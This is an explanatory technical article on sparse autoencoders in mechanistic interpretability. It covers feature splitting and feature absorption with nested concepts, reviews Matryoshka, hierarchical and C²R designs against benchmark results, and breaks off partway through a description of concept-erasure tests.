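# Hierarchical and multi-branch sparse autoencoders: separating nested and overlapping concepts in neural networks

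## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how do concepts nest or overlap?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few vectors, chosen from thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each vector stands for one concept, such as dogs, the colour red or the past tense. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. An ordinary SAE keeps its vectors in an unordered list, but concepts can nest, as corgis do within dogs, or overlap, as red things and triangles do. Hierarchical and multi-branch SAEs build some of these relations into the autoencoder.

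### Concepts as directions

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called the layer's activations. A language model produces one such list per token (a word or a piece of a word), and in a small model the list might hold 768 numbers. Interpretability researchers treat the list as a vector x in d-dimensional space, where d is the length of the list and each coordinate is one neuron's output.

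The simplest way to read such a vector is one neuron at a time. This works for some image-classifier neurons, which respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

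Directions in the space are a better candidate. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) had an image generator draw an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together, then fed the three pictures to a vision network. The vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically clear in the network's activations and absent from the raw pixels. Subtraction also works. "Pink ball" minus "ball" is roughly the same vector as "pink elephant" minus "elephant", so there seems to be a direction for pink regardless of the object. SAEs assume that concepts are linear directions, but how widely this holds is an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes linear directions as a useful approximation in some settings and lists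 counterexamples, including concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces.

Representing concepts as directions may also explain why neurons are so hard to interpret. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, where the presence of one concept makes others appear slightly present too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to represent five input features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network learned to represent only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time,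 it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. The network can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together.

With five feature directions and only two axes, each axis inevitably responds to several features, so each neuron is polysemantic. The same shortage of axes might explain polysemantic neurons in large language models, but this is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

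### The autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this with two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes n numbers, where n is usually several times d, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take the following form as their baseline:

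z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E is a matrix with n rows and d columns, D is a matrix with d rows and n columns, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the n units is a latent. Many papers say "feature" instead, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also describes latents as hidden neurons, though they are not units of the network under study. The number zᵢ is the activation of latent i on this input. Column i of D is the decoder direction of latent i. The latent adds this vector, multiplied by its activation, to the reconstruction. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary.

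Training adjusts E, D, b and c so as to make this loss small on average over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation x and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the weight given to sparsity. Without the second term, the SAE could copy x perfectly by using any number of latents at once, which would not help explain x.

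Ideally, training would penalise the number of active latents. The average of this number over a dataset is the SAE's L0, the usual measure of sparsity. But the count provides no useful gradient, because changing an activation from 0.70 to 0.69 doesn't change the count. The sum of activations works as a substitute, provided that the decoder directions keep length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction.

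The stand-in has a side effect, which researchers call shrinkage: it pushes activations below the values that would reconstruct the input best. Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty and taking up an activation function from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013):

z = TopK(E(x − b))

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The designer chooses L0 directly, as k, so the loss is just the squared error. (A common variant, BatchTopK, keeps the B × k largest numbers across a batch of B inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.) Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

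Suppose a network with two-dimensional activations stores redness along (1, 0) and triangularity along (0, 1). A dictionary of three latents holds these two directions plus a third, (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one. A red triangle has activation x = (3, 4). If the constants are zero and each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, a common starting point for training, the encoder computes 3 for the first latent, 4 for the second, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the third. All three are positive, so ReLU keeps them, and the decoder returns 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), twice the input. Training would have to correct the encoder to remove this error. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 5 and returns 5(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which equals the input.

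So two different codes reconstruct this input perfectly. One is (3, 4, 0), meaning "red and triangular", and the other is (0, 0, 5), a single latent for "red triangle". With λ = 1, the first has a loss of 7 and the second a loss of 5, so training on this input alone would favour the combined latent, even though the network in this example stores colour and shape separately. The penalty also causes shrinkage here. If the third latent has activation a, the loss is (5 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 4.5. A dictionary also has to reconstruct other inputs, such as red squares and blue triangles, and how often each occurs affects which latents are worth having.

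Still, the example shows that low error and low L0 do not guarantee latents that match the network's concepts. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every input perfectly by covering the whole space with latents, but the latents would be uninformative.

### Nested concepts and overlapping attributes

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) defines a parent concept as one that is more general than its child and whose presence is typically implied by the child's. The child can be a kind of the parent, as a corgi is a kind of dog and a comma is a kind of punctuation mark. It can also be a specific aspect of the parent, as a tennis racket is of tennis.

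In terms of vectors, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, write a nested concept as a sum, following earlier work on the geometry of language models:

corgi = dog + (corgi given dog)

The second part carries whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Overlapping attributes add up in the same way (red triangle = red + triangular), so we have to look at which combinations occur to tell nesting from overlap. Red and triangular allow four combinations (neither, red only, triangular only, and both), while dog and corgi allow only three, because every corgi is a dog.

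Nested concepts fit a tree because the child never occurs without its parent. Each concept in a tree has at most one parent, so corgi goes under dog and dog under animal. Colours and shapes fit a tree poorly. If the tree sorts by colour first, "triangular" has to appear again under every colour, and no single node stands for triangles in general. If it sorts by shape first, each colour has to be repeated under every shape. With ten colours and ten shapes, such a tree has 10 + 100 = 110 nodes, while two separate lists need only 20 entries. Adding ten textures brings the tree to 1,110 nodes and the lists to 30 entries.

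A tree can instead have red and triangular as two unrelated nodes at the top, but it then has no good place for "red triangle". If we put it under red, the tree doesn't record that it is triangular. Grandien and colleagues therefore use a directed graph without cycles, in which a concept may have several parents.

A graph can record that a red triangle is both red and triangular, but it doesn't determine whether the dictionary should have a separate latent for red triangles. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) think it should not, at least where colour and shape are independent in the network. They treat the combined latent as a distortion caused by the pressure to use few latents, as in the toy case above. With nested concepts, the same pressure can make a latent for corgis take over part of the role of the latent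 for dogs, which then doesn't activate on corgis.

Separating red from triangular can mean two things. In the weaker sense, a dictionary is disentangled if each latent responds to one concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) uses the word in a similar way, for turning polysemantic signals into components with one meaning each. In the stronger sense, one can also change each concept without changing the others. Researchers test this by steering the network, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations, running the remaining layers, and checking what has changed in the output.

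Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, insist on distinguishing whether a latent responds to only one concept from whether changing it affects only that concept, because the usual evidence for the first is correlational. A latent might be active on all red things and nothing else, and adding its direction might still change the network's output about shape, since later layers may use that direction for more than colour. A latent that responds to only one concept may also cover only part of it. For example, ten latents could each respond to a different subset of red things. Mueller and colleagues score this separately as completeness, which is high when a single latent accounts for a concept and low when the concept is spread over many.

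### Adding structure to a flat dictionary

Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy predate SAEs for language models. In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010) arranged the elements of a dictionary in a tree and used an element in a reconstruction only if they also used all its ancestors. They learned dictionaries for image patches and for topics in text, but had to fix the shape of the tree in advance. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) explains that groups that overlap without forming a tree make the optimisation harder.

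Training a flat SAE imposes no hierarchy on its latents. The simplest addition is an order. Bussmann and colleagues require the first latents in the list to reconstruct the input on their own, which pushes general concepts to the front. Muchane and colleagues add a gate by giving each general latent a small SAE that runs only when that latent is active. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) also makes children depend on parents, but it revises the assignment of children to parents during training, so the tree is learned rather than fixed beforehand. A sequential encoder picks one latent, subtracts that latent's contribution from the activation, and looks for the next latent in what remains. Branches give each family of concepts, such as all the colours, its own encoder, route or reserved place in the dictionary. Of these methods, branches address overlap most directly, because colour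 and shape can sit in different branches with neither above the other.

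## Why does an ordinary sparse autoencoder lose the general concept?

When a flat SAE's corgi latent is active in place of its dog latent, the "dog" latent stands for dogs other than corgis. The leading explanation is that the pressure for sparsity rewards this arrangement. This explanation holds up well in small examples, but larger experiments complicate it.

### Feature splitting

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary can cause a general concept to lose its latent. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. Their smallest dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, an effect the researchers called feature splitting. One was most active on letters and another on digits. The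 third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text.

The finer latents can carry information that a single base64 latent doesn't capture. The digit latent, for example, seems to come from how the model divides text into tokens. Two digits in a row would form a single token, so after a lone digit the model can predict something other than a digit.

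Splitting also doesn't necessarily make a dictionary hard to use. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase l and another for those that start with a capital L. No single latent stands for "starts with L", but the two together cover it, and it is easy to see that they are divided by case.

### Feature absorption

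Chanin and colleagues also found a less benign variant, which they named feature absorption. The dictionary has a latent for the general concept, and it is active on most inputs that contain the concept. On some inputs that contain it, however, a more specific latent is active instead, and these exceptions look arbitrary.

Two vectors are enough to see why. Let p be the direction for "dog" and c the direction for whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Both have length one and they are at right angles. A dog of another breed has activation p, and a corgi has activation p + c. No input equals c alone, because every corgi is a dog. Now compare two dictionaries of two latents each:

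| Dictionary | Code for another dog (p) | Code for a corgi (p + c) | Latents active on a corgi | Sum of activations on a corgi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, and they have the same sparsity penalty on other dogs. On corgis, the second dictionary has a lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their activations. Training with a sparsity penalty therefore favors the dictionary in which the dog latent is inactive on corgis.

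The encoder can easily produce this code. If the dog latent's encoder weights are p − c, it computes (p − c)·p = 1 on a dog that isn't a corgi and (p − c)·(p + c) = 0 on a corgi. Its decoder direction is still p, so anyone who examined only the decoder would think the latent detects all dogs, when it detects only dogs that aren't corgis.

Training can also reach this state gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove this with a family of dictionaries in which the child latent takes over a share δ of the parent direction. On a corgi, the parent latent then has activation 1 − δ, and the child latent's decoder points along c + δp. If the decoder directions keep length one, the sum of activations is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls continuously from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. (Their proof leaves the decoder direction unscaled, so the sum drops from 2 to 1.) Every small step towards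 absorption therefore lowers the penalty while the reconstruction stays perfect, and the average penalty falls more when the child occurs more often.

This argument depends on nesting. If c could occur without p, as with two overlapping attributes, the second dictionary could build c only by subtracting p from the combined latent. ReLU rules out the negative activation this requires, so the best reconstruction would be (p + c)/2, with a squared error of 0.5. Inputs that contain only the child therefore discourage absorption, but there are no such inputs when the concepts are nested.

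Chanin and colleagues checked the argument by training small SAEs on artificial data. They used four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and gave the SAE four latents. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then restricted feature 1 to inputs that also contained feature 0, keeping its overall frequency at 5%. After this change, the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 combined both features, and the latent for feature 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

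Absorption is less complete when concepts vary in strength. A combined latent fixes the ratio of parent to child, so the SAE can use the parent latent as a correction. In a version where the parent's strength varied, the parent latent activated at 0.22 when parent and child were both at full strength, at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption, which resembles what later work calls soft absorption. It also appeared when the nesting was imperfect. With a child that occurred on its own 5% of the time, the parent latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the child was present.

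Absorption doesn't require a penalty on activations either. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no such penalty, absorbed the parent in a similar test with 12 features. When it uses one fewer latent on a corgi, it can use that latent to represent something else, which lowers the reconstruction error.

### Measuring absorption in language models

To detect absorption in a real model, researchers need a general concept they can check for in every input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. The word "short" starts with S, so a latent for "short" is a child of a latent for "starts with S".

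The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, a few worked examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the model's activations at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The weights of the probe for S define a direction, which serves as a reference for where the model represents "starts with S". The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the rest.

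For each letter, they then picked the latent most similar to the probe. These latents classified words less well than the probes did in every SAE. In sparser SAEs, the letter latents were seldom active on a wrong word but missed many right ones. In denser SAEs, they missed few right words but were active on many wrong ones.

In one SAE, on layer 3, a latent looked like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed words and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that particular word activated instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

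Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than setting any other latent to zero. When they removed the probe direction from the "short" latent before zeroing it, the zeroing no longer had a significant effect. So the word latent had taken over supplying the letter information that later layers used.

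Their absorption rate generalises this case. For each letter, they start with the single best latent and add others as long as each addition raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting, as with l and L, from counting as absorption. They then collect the words for which the probe gives the right letter but none of these main latents activates, and estimate how much each remaining latent affects the model's answer. A word counts as a case of absorption if the most influential latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect on the model's output scores exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0. The rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

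Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they examined. Most came from a public collection for Gemma-2-2B, and some they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied widely from letter to letter, but no choice of width and sparsity solved the problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem that narrow SAEs have with correlated concepts. In practice, absorption is most worrying when someone relies on a latent to be active every time its concept appears, for example to monitor a model for deception.

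The rate is conservative because it ignores words on which a main latent is weakly active and words on which several latents share the absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the activations at the word itself has little effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight measures of SAE quality, removed these restrictions by dropping the intervention on the model. They measure how much of the probe direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. Let M be the total from the main latents and A the total from other latents that point the same way. If the main latents account for less of the probe direction than the activation contains, the word's score is

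A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is zero. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. In the family of dictionaries above, with p as the probe direction, M is 1 − δ and A is δ, so a corgi's score is exactly δ. Chanin and colleagues' original rate would register only δ = 1. The newer score is more sensitive and works at every layer, but it doesn't establish that the model uses what the absorbing latents contribute.

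Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. As they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries. A higher L0 reduced absorption.

The severity of the problem also depends on the network. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SAEBench's code to score flat BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 100 active latents. The score was 0.191 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.147 on Llama-3-8B, but only 0.007 on Qwen3-8B. All these numbers concern spelling, which is convenient to test but not what most people want an SAE for. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

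Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, dispute that absorption is a relation between parent and child. They found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs, and none lay inside its parent latent. In 99.99% of cases neither latent contained the other. This seems to be partly a matter of definition, because an absorbing latent is active on words where the parent latent is inactive, so its activations can hardly form a subset of the parent's. In the example with p and c, the two latents are never active together, even though all corgis are dogs.

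*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that each absorbing latent accounted for only about 1% of the words that its parent latent missed. A letter latent therefore tends to have many small gaps, and finding one of them (such as "short") does little to repair it. It also reports that how often a letter latent misses words correlates only weakly with absorption (0.15), but the correlation rises to 0.95 when counting only the misses on which another latent related to the letter is active.

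### When the children disappear instead

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict when absorption will occur, but it uses the word for nearly the reverse of the process Chanin and colleagues describe. In Chanin and colleagues' usage, the parent latent stops firing and child latents represent its concept instead. In *HiPACE*, the child latents disappear and a single latent for the family, such as one for fruit, covers apple, banana and pear.

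The artificial data have a parent direction v and K further directions r₁, …, r_K, all of length one and at right angles to one another. Child i is the vector uᵢ = v + αrᵢ, so α determines how much the children differ. Each child is present with a fixed probability, independently of the others. If k children are present, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their directions rᵢ. The loss for a code is its squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent.

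A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs this activation exactly and costs λk. A dictionary that contains only v uses one latent, misses all the differences, and costs α²k + λ. The parent-only dictionary is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For example, with α² = 0.5 and three children present, the boundary is at λ = 0.75. As k grows, the boundary falls towards α². With only one child present there is no boundary, because the child latent gives a loss of λ and the parent latent gives a loss of λ + α².

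The dog and the corgi are an example of that last case, so the formula doesn't apply to them. The child vectors uᵢ already contain the parent direction, just as (p + c)/√2 does, so what Zhang and colleagues treat as intact coding of the children is what Chanin and colleagues would call full absorption. In an appendix, *HiPACE* distinguishes several meanings of "absorption" and acknowledges that the theorem does not predict absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense.

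A third dictionary in the same model represents the parent and the differences separately, with one latent for v and one for each difference. It needs k + 1 latents for an exact reconstruction, one more than the child dictionary, so its penalty is higher. Leaving out only some of the differences doesn't help, because each omission lowers the penalty by λ and raises the reconstruction error by α², so the loss is lowest with all of them or none. The objective therefore favours losing either the parent latent or the children, depending on λ, and never favours keeping both.

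Zhang and colleagues first tested the boundary on 30 versions of the artificial data. In every version, the point where parent coding gave a lower loss on half the samples was within 5.3% of the prediction. This test compares the losses of two given dictionaries, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show what an SAE learns in training. They also trained TopK SAEs in 16 settings, and in 12 of them the SAEs switched roughly where the formula predicted.

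A test on real SAEs used families of nouns from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, and public SAEs for a small language model, Pythia-160m. For each family, it estimated a parent direction and child directions from the model's activations, then measured how well the SAE's decoder directions matched them. The parent should match better relative to the children where the formula gives a lower boundary, so the boundary and the parent's relative match should be negatively correlated.

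They fixed the details of the statistic on 50 families before testing it on families they had not yet scored. After they controlled for family size, the correlation was −0.61 on layer 6 (75 families) and −0.91 on layer 11 (41 families). As a control, they replaced the children in each family with children from other families. None of the 500 shuffles produced a correlation as strong.

So the pattern depends on real families and carries over to new ones, but it is weaker evidence for the formula itself. Nobody can observe k in ordinary text, so Zhang and colleagues substitute the size of the family. Because they also control for family size, the correlation mostly reflects how much the children differ from one another. They note that the shuffled families don't match the real ones in word frequency, lexical similarity or depth in the hierarchy.

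The preregistered test also failed. It required the share of a family's words on which the same latent was most active to have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the boundary. The correlation was +0.41, which they traced to family size. They developed the successful statistic afterwards. When they steered the model, adding the parent direction or a child direction raised its score for the parent category by the same amount, so steering didn't distinguish the two directions.

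### An experiment with neither recovery nor absorption

The comparisons so far involve dictionaries whose latents line up with the true directions or with simple combinations of them. Training might not produce any of these dictionaries. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) investigates this with an experiment on MAIS-O43, an open problem from Lionel Levine's research agenda on superposition.

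The data contain 256 known features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. In a nested pair, the child c occurs only with its parent p, and the experimenter chooses what fraction of the pairs is nested. Recovery means that every feature has its own latent, whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.95 with the feature. A merge is a latent that is close to a mixture of two features but not to either one. The combined latent (p + c)/√2 would count as a merge, since its cosine with both p and c is 0.71.

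Plascencia trained 200 SAEs under the full protocol, which computes every update from all 262,144 training samples. These covered 10 of the 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained on small batches as is usual in practice, covered all 165. None of the SAEs recovered the dictionary or contained a merge.

The 200 full-protocol SAEs nevertheless reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times too dense. In one setting without nesting, a typical input contained eight features but activated about 123 of the 256 latents. The cosine between the median feature and its closest latent averaged 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. In the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, training for twice as long raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Doubling the dictionary to 512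 latents helped more, but still only 3.6% of the features had a latent of their own.

This result is weaker evidence against the sparsity account, which predicts merges wherever concepts nest, than it first appears. Levine's agenda proves that merging is optimal in a case with two features, but the proof assumes the best possible code for every input, whereas an SAE has to compute its code in one pass through a linear layer and a ReLU. The SAEs here also failed when no features were nested, so something other than nesting was already causing them to fail.

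The design may be part of the reason. The protocol uses a plain ReLU SAE with a penalty on the sum of activations, the version most prone to shrinkage. At the protocol's largest penalty, activations shrank and the codes became denser. Plascencia did not test TopK or other designs that avoid this. The data are also much more crowded than in Chanin and colleagues' toy example, which had four features at right angles, with fewer than one present at a time on average. The experiment can't isolate the effect of nesting, because nesting a pair also cuts the child's frequency from 1 input in 32 to 1 in 1,024.

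SAEs trained on language models don't seem to be in the same state, or at least not completely, since Chanin and colleagues found latents that clearly aligned with most of their letter probes. The example with p and c explains which way the sparsity penalty pushes once latents roughly match concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that they will match.

### Penalising absorption across inputs

Jin and colleagues trace absorption to the fact that the usual sparsity constraints apply to each input separately. On any single corgi, one combined latent is cheaper than two. The inconsistency only appears across inputs, where the same concept, dog, is sometimes the work of one latent and sometimes of another. Their remedy, C²R, is an extra penalty over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and adds a term proportional to

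ρ²(‖zᵢ‖₂ + ‖zⱼ‖₂)

Here ρ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, or zero if the cosine is negative, and ‖zᵢ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch.

In a batch of 20 corgis and 80 other dogs, the ordinary sum of activations is 120 for the dictionary {p, c} and 108 for {p, (p + c)/√2}, so minimising it favours absorption. The sum in brackets is √100 + √20 = 14.5 for the first dictionary and √80 + √40 = 15.3 for the second, so minimising it favours the first. The factor ρ² strengthens this preference, because it is 0 for the first dictionary and 0.5 for the second. With more corgis than other dogs, the sum in brackets would favour absorption again. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee requires a condition of this kind, which held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they examined.

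On Gemma-2-2B, C²R lowered the absorption score from 0.191 to 0.066, averaged over five runs, without making reconstruction worse. OrtSAE, an earlier method that directly penalises similar decoder directions, reached 0.082, and its confidence interval overlaps with C²R's. A Matryoshka SAE did better than either, at 0.036, but its reconstruction was slightly worse (0.960 against 0.963, where 1 is perfect). On Qwen3-8B, C²R had the lowest absorption, though absorption was rare there to begin with. On Llama-3-8B, Jin and colleagues report 0.041 for C²R and 0.035 for Matryoshka, although they write that C²R has the lowest absorption on larger models too.

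## Does training nested dictionaries keep general concepts intact?

Matryoshka SAEs did well in Jin and colleagues' comparison, although the Matryoshka loss has no term for absorption. The general latents also have to reconstruct every input without the specific ones, so a dog latent that doesn't activate on corgis causes a large error. Training therefore mostly keeps general latents active where they should be. The main objection is that it also tends to mix some of the child concept into the parent latent.

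### One loss for each prefix

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as a flat SAE, but the order of its latents matters. The designer chooses a series of growing sizes, the last of which is the full dictionary. For each size m, the decoder builds a separate reconstruction from the first m latents, which form a prefix of the list:

x̂ₘ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and b is the same for every prefix. The loss is the sum of the squared errors over all the chosen sizes:

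L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

If the SAE uses a sparsity penalty, each prefix gets its own, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) writes out. TopK and BatchTopK versions need none.

With five nested dictionary sizes, the earliest latents contribute to all five reconstructions and the last ones to only one. An early latent therefore lowers the loss most if it helps reconstruct many inputs, so training favours general concepts there. The name "Matryoshka" comes from an earlier method, named after Russian nesting dolls, that trains every prefix of an embedding to be useful on its own.

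The corgi example shows how nested training affects absorption. The SAE has two latents and prefixes of size 1 and 2, and the first latent has direction p, for "dog". A corgi's activation vector is p + c. If the first latent doesn't activate on a corgi, the first prefix reconstructs nothing and its squared error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. If the latent has activation 1, only c is missing and the error is 1. The second prefix can reach zero error in both cases, using (p + c)/√2 as the second direction in the first case and c in the second. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every corgi. The SAE can't avoid this by activating the dog latent only for the short prefix, because the encoder computes each activation once and every prefix that includes the latent uses the same value.

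A sparsity penalty still favors absorption. If each prefix adds a penalty of λ times the sum of its activations, the total loss for a corgi is 1 + 3λ without absorption and 2 + 1.41λ with it. Absorption again gives the lower loss once λ is above about 0.63.

The order of the latents also matters. If the dog and corgi latents are both in the first prefix, every prefix contains both, and the incentive to absorb is the same as in a flat SAE. If the corgi latent comes first, the nested loss even favours the combined direction, because that direction alone reconstructs corgis perfectly.

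The same reasoning applies to overlapping attributes. Suppose the first prefix contains latents for red and triangular. If both were inactive on the red triangle (3, 4), the first prefix would have a squared error of 25. Activating them reconstructs the red triangle completely, so a later "red triangle" latent can't reduce the error any further.

### Random and fixed prefixes

Two versions of this method appeared in December 2024, one by Noa Nabeshima and one by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda. Bussmann and colleagues later described both in a joint paper.

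Nabeshima's version draws new prefix lengths for every batch. In the joint paper's toy experiment, it uses ten prefixes per batch from a truncated Pareto distribution, which produces many short prefixes and few long ones. It always includes the full dictionary. During training, a boundary can fall between any two latents, but it seldom falls between close neighbours.

The other version fixes the prefix sizes in advance. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. No boundary separates two latents in the same group, so a parent and child that are both among the first 2,048 latents have no protection.

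In dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, random prefixes did about as well as fixed ones on most measures and slightly worse on two. Bussmann and colleagues chose fixed prefixes for their main experiment, partly because random ones can complicate training across several processors. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same kind of nested groups to a protein language model.

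### From a toy tree to Gemma-2-2B

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 20 features nested in a known tree. A flat SAE with 20 latents absorbed the parents. In a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, the parent latents stayed active, and each decoder direction lined up with one true feature, apart from small traces of others. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the researchers report adjusting the penalty to match L0 to the true average of 1.23 active features per input only for the Matryoshka SAE.

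The second experiment used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A flat SAE with 300 latents had one that was active on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a flat SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest match was often inactive on Lily and Sue, which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had latents for Lily and Sue, but its general latent for female words stayed active on those names. This is a single, hand-picked example, but it shows absorption outside the first-letter task.

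For the main test, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with L0 values from 20 to 320, and compared them with six flat designs. These were the results at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | Flat BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

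Some loss in reconstruction is expected, because absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with fewer active latents. The lost accuracy may have little effect on the language model's predictions. When the researchers replaced Gemma's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were about as good with the Matryoshka SAE as with flat ones, at least at higher L0 values. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

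The first-letter task is a narrow test, so Bussmann and colleagues also used sparse probing, which checks whether a single latent can classify whole texts. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks on subjects such as profession, sentiment and programming language, they picked the most relevant latent, averaged its activation over the text, and trained a simple classifier on that average. Matryoshka SAEs beat flat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 and beat all the other designs at low L0.

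Targeted concept erasure is a more demanding test. It sets a few latents to zero in order to remove one concept, then checks whether other concepts survive. Bussmann and colleagues used two versions:

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every nurse is a woman. A classifier for professions will then partly rely on gender. The experimenters zero the latents that represent gender and measure how accurately the classifier now identifies professions.
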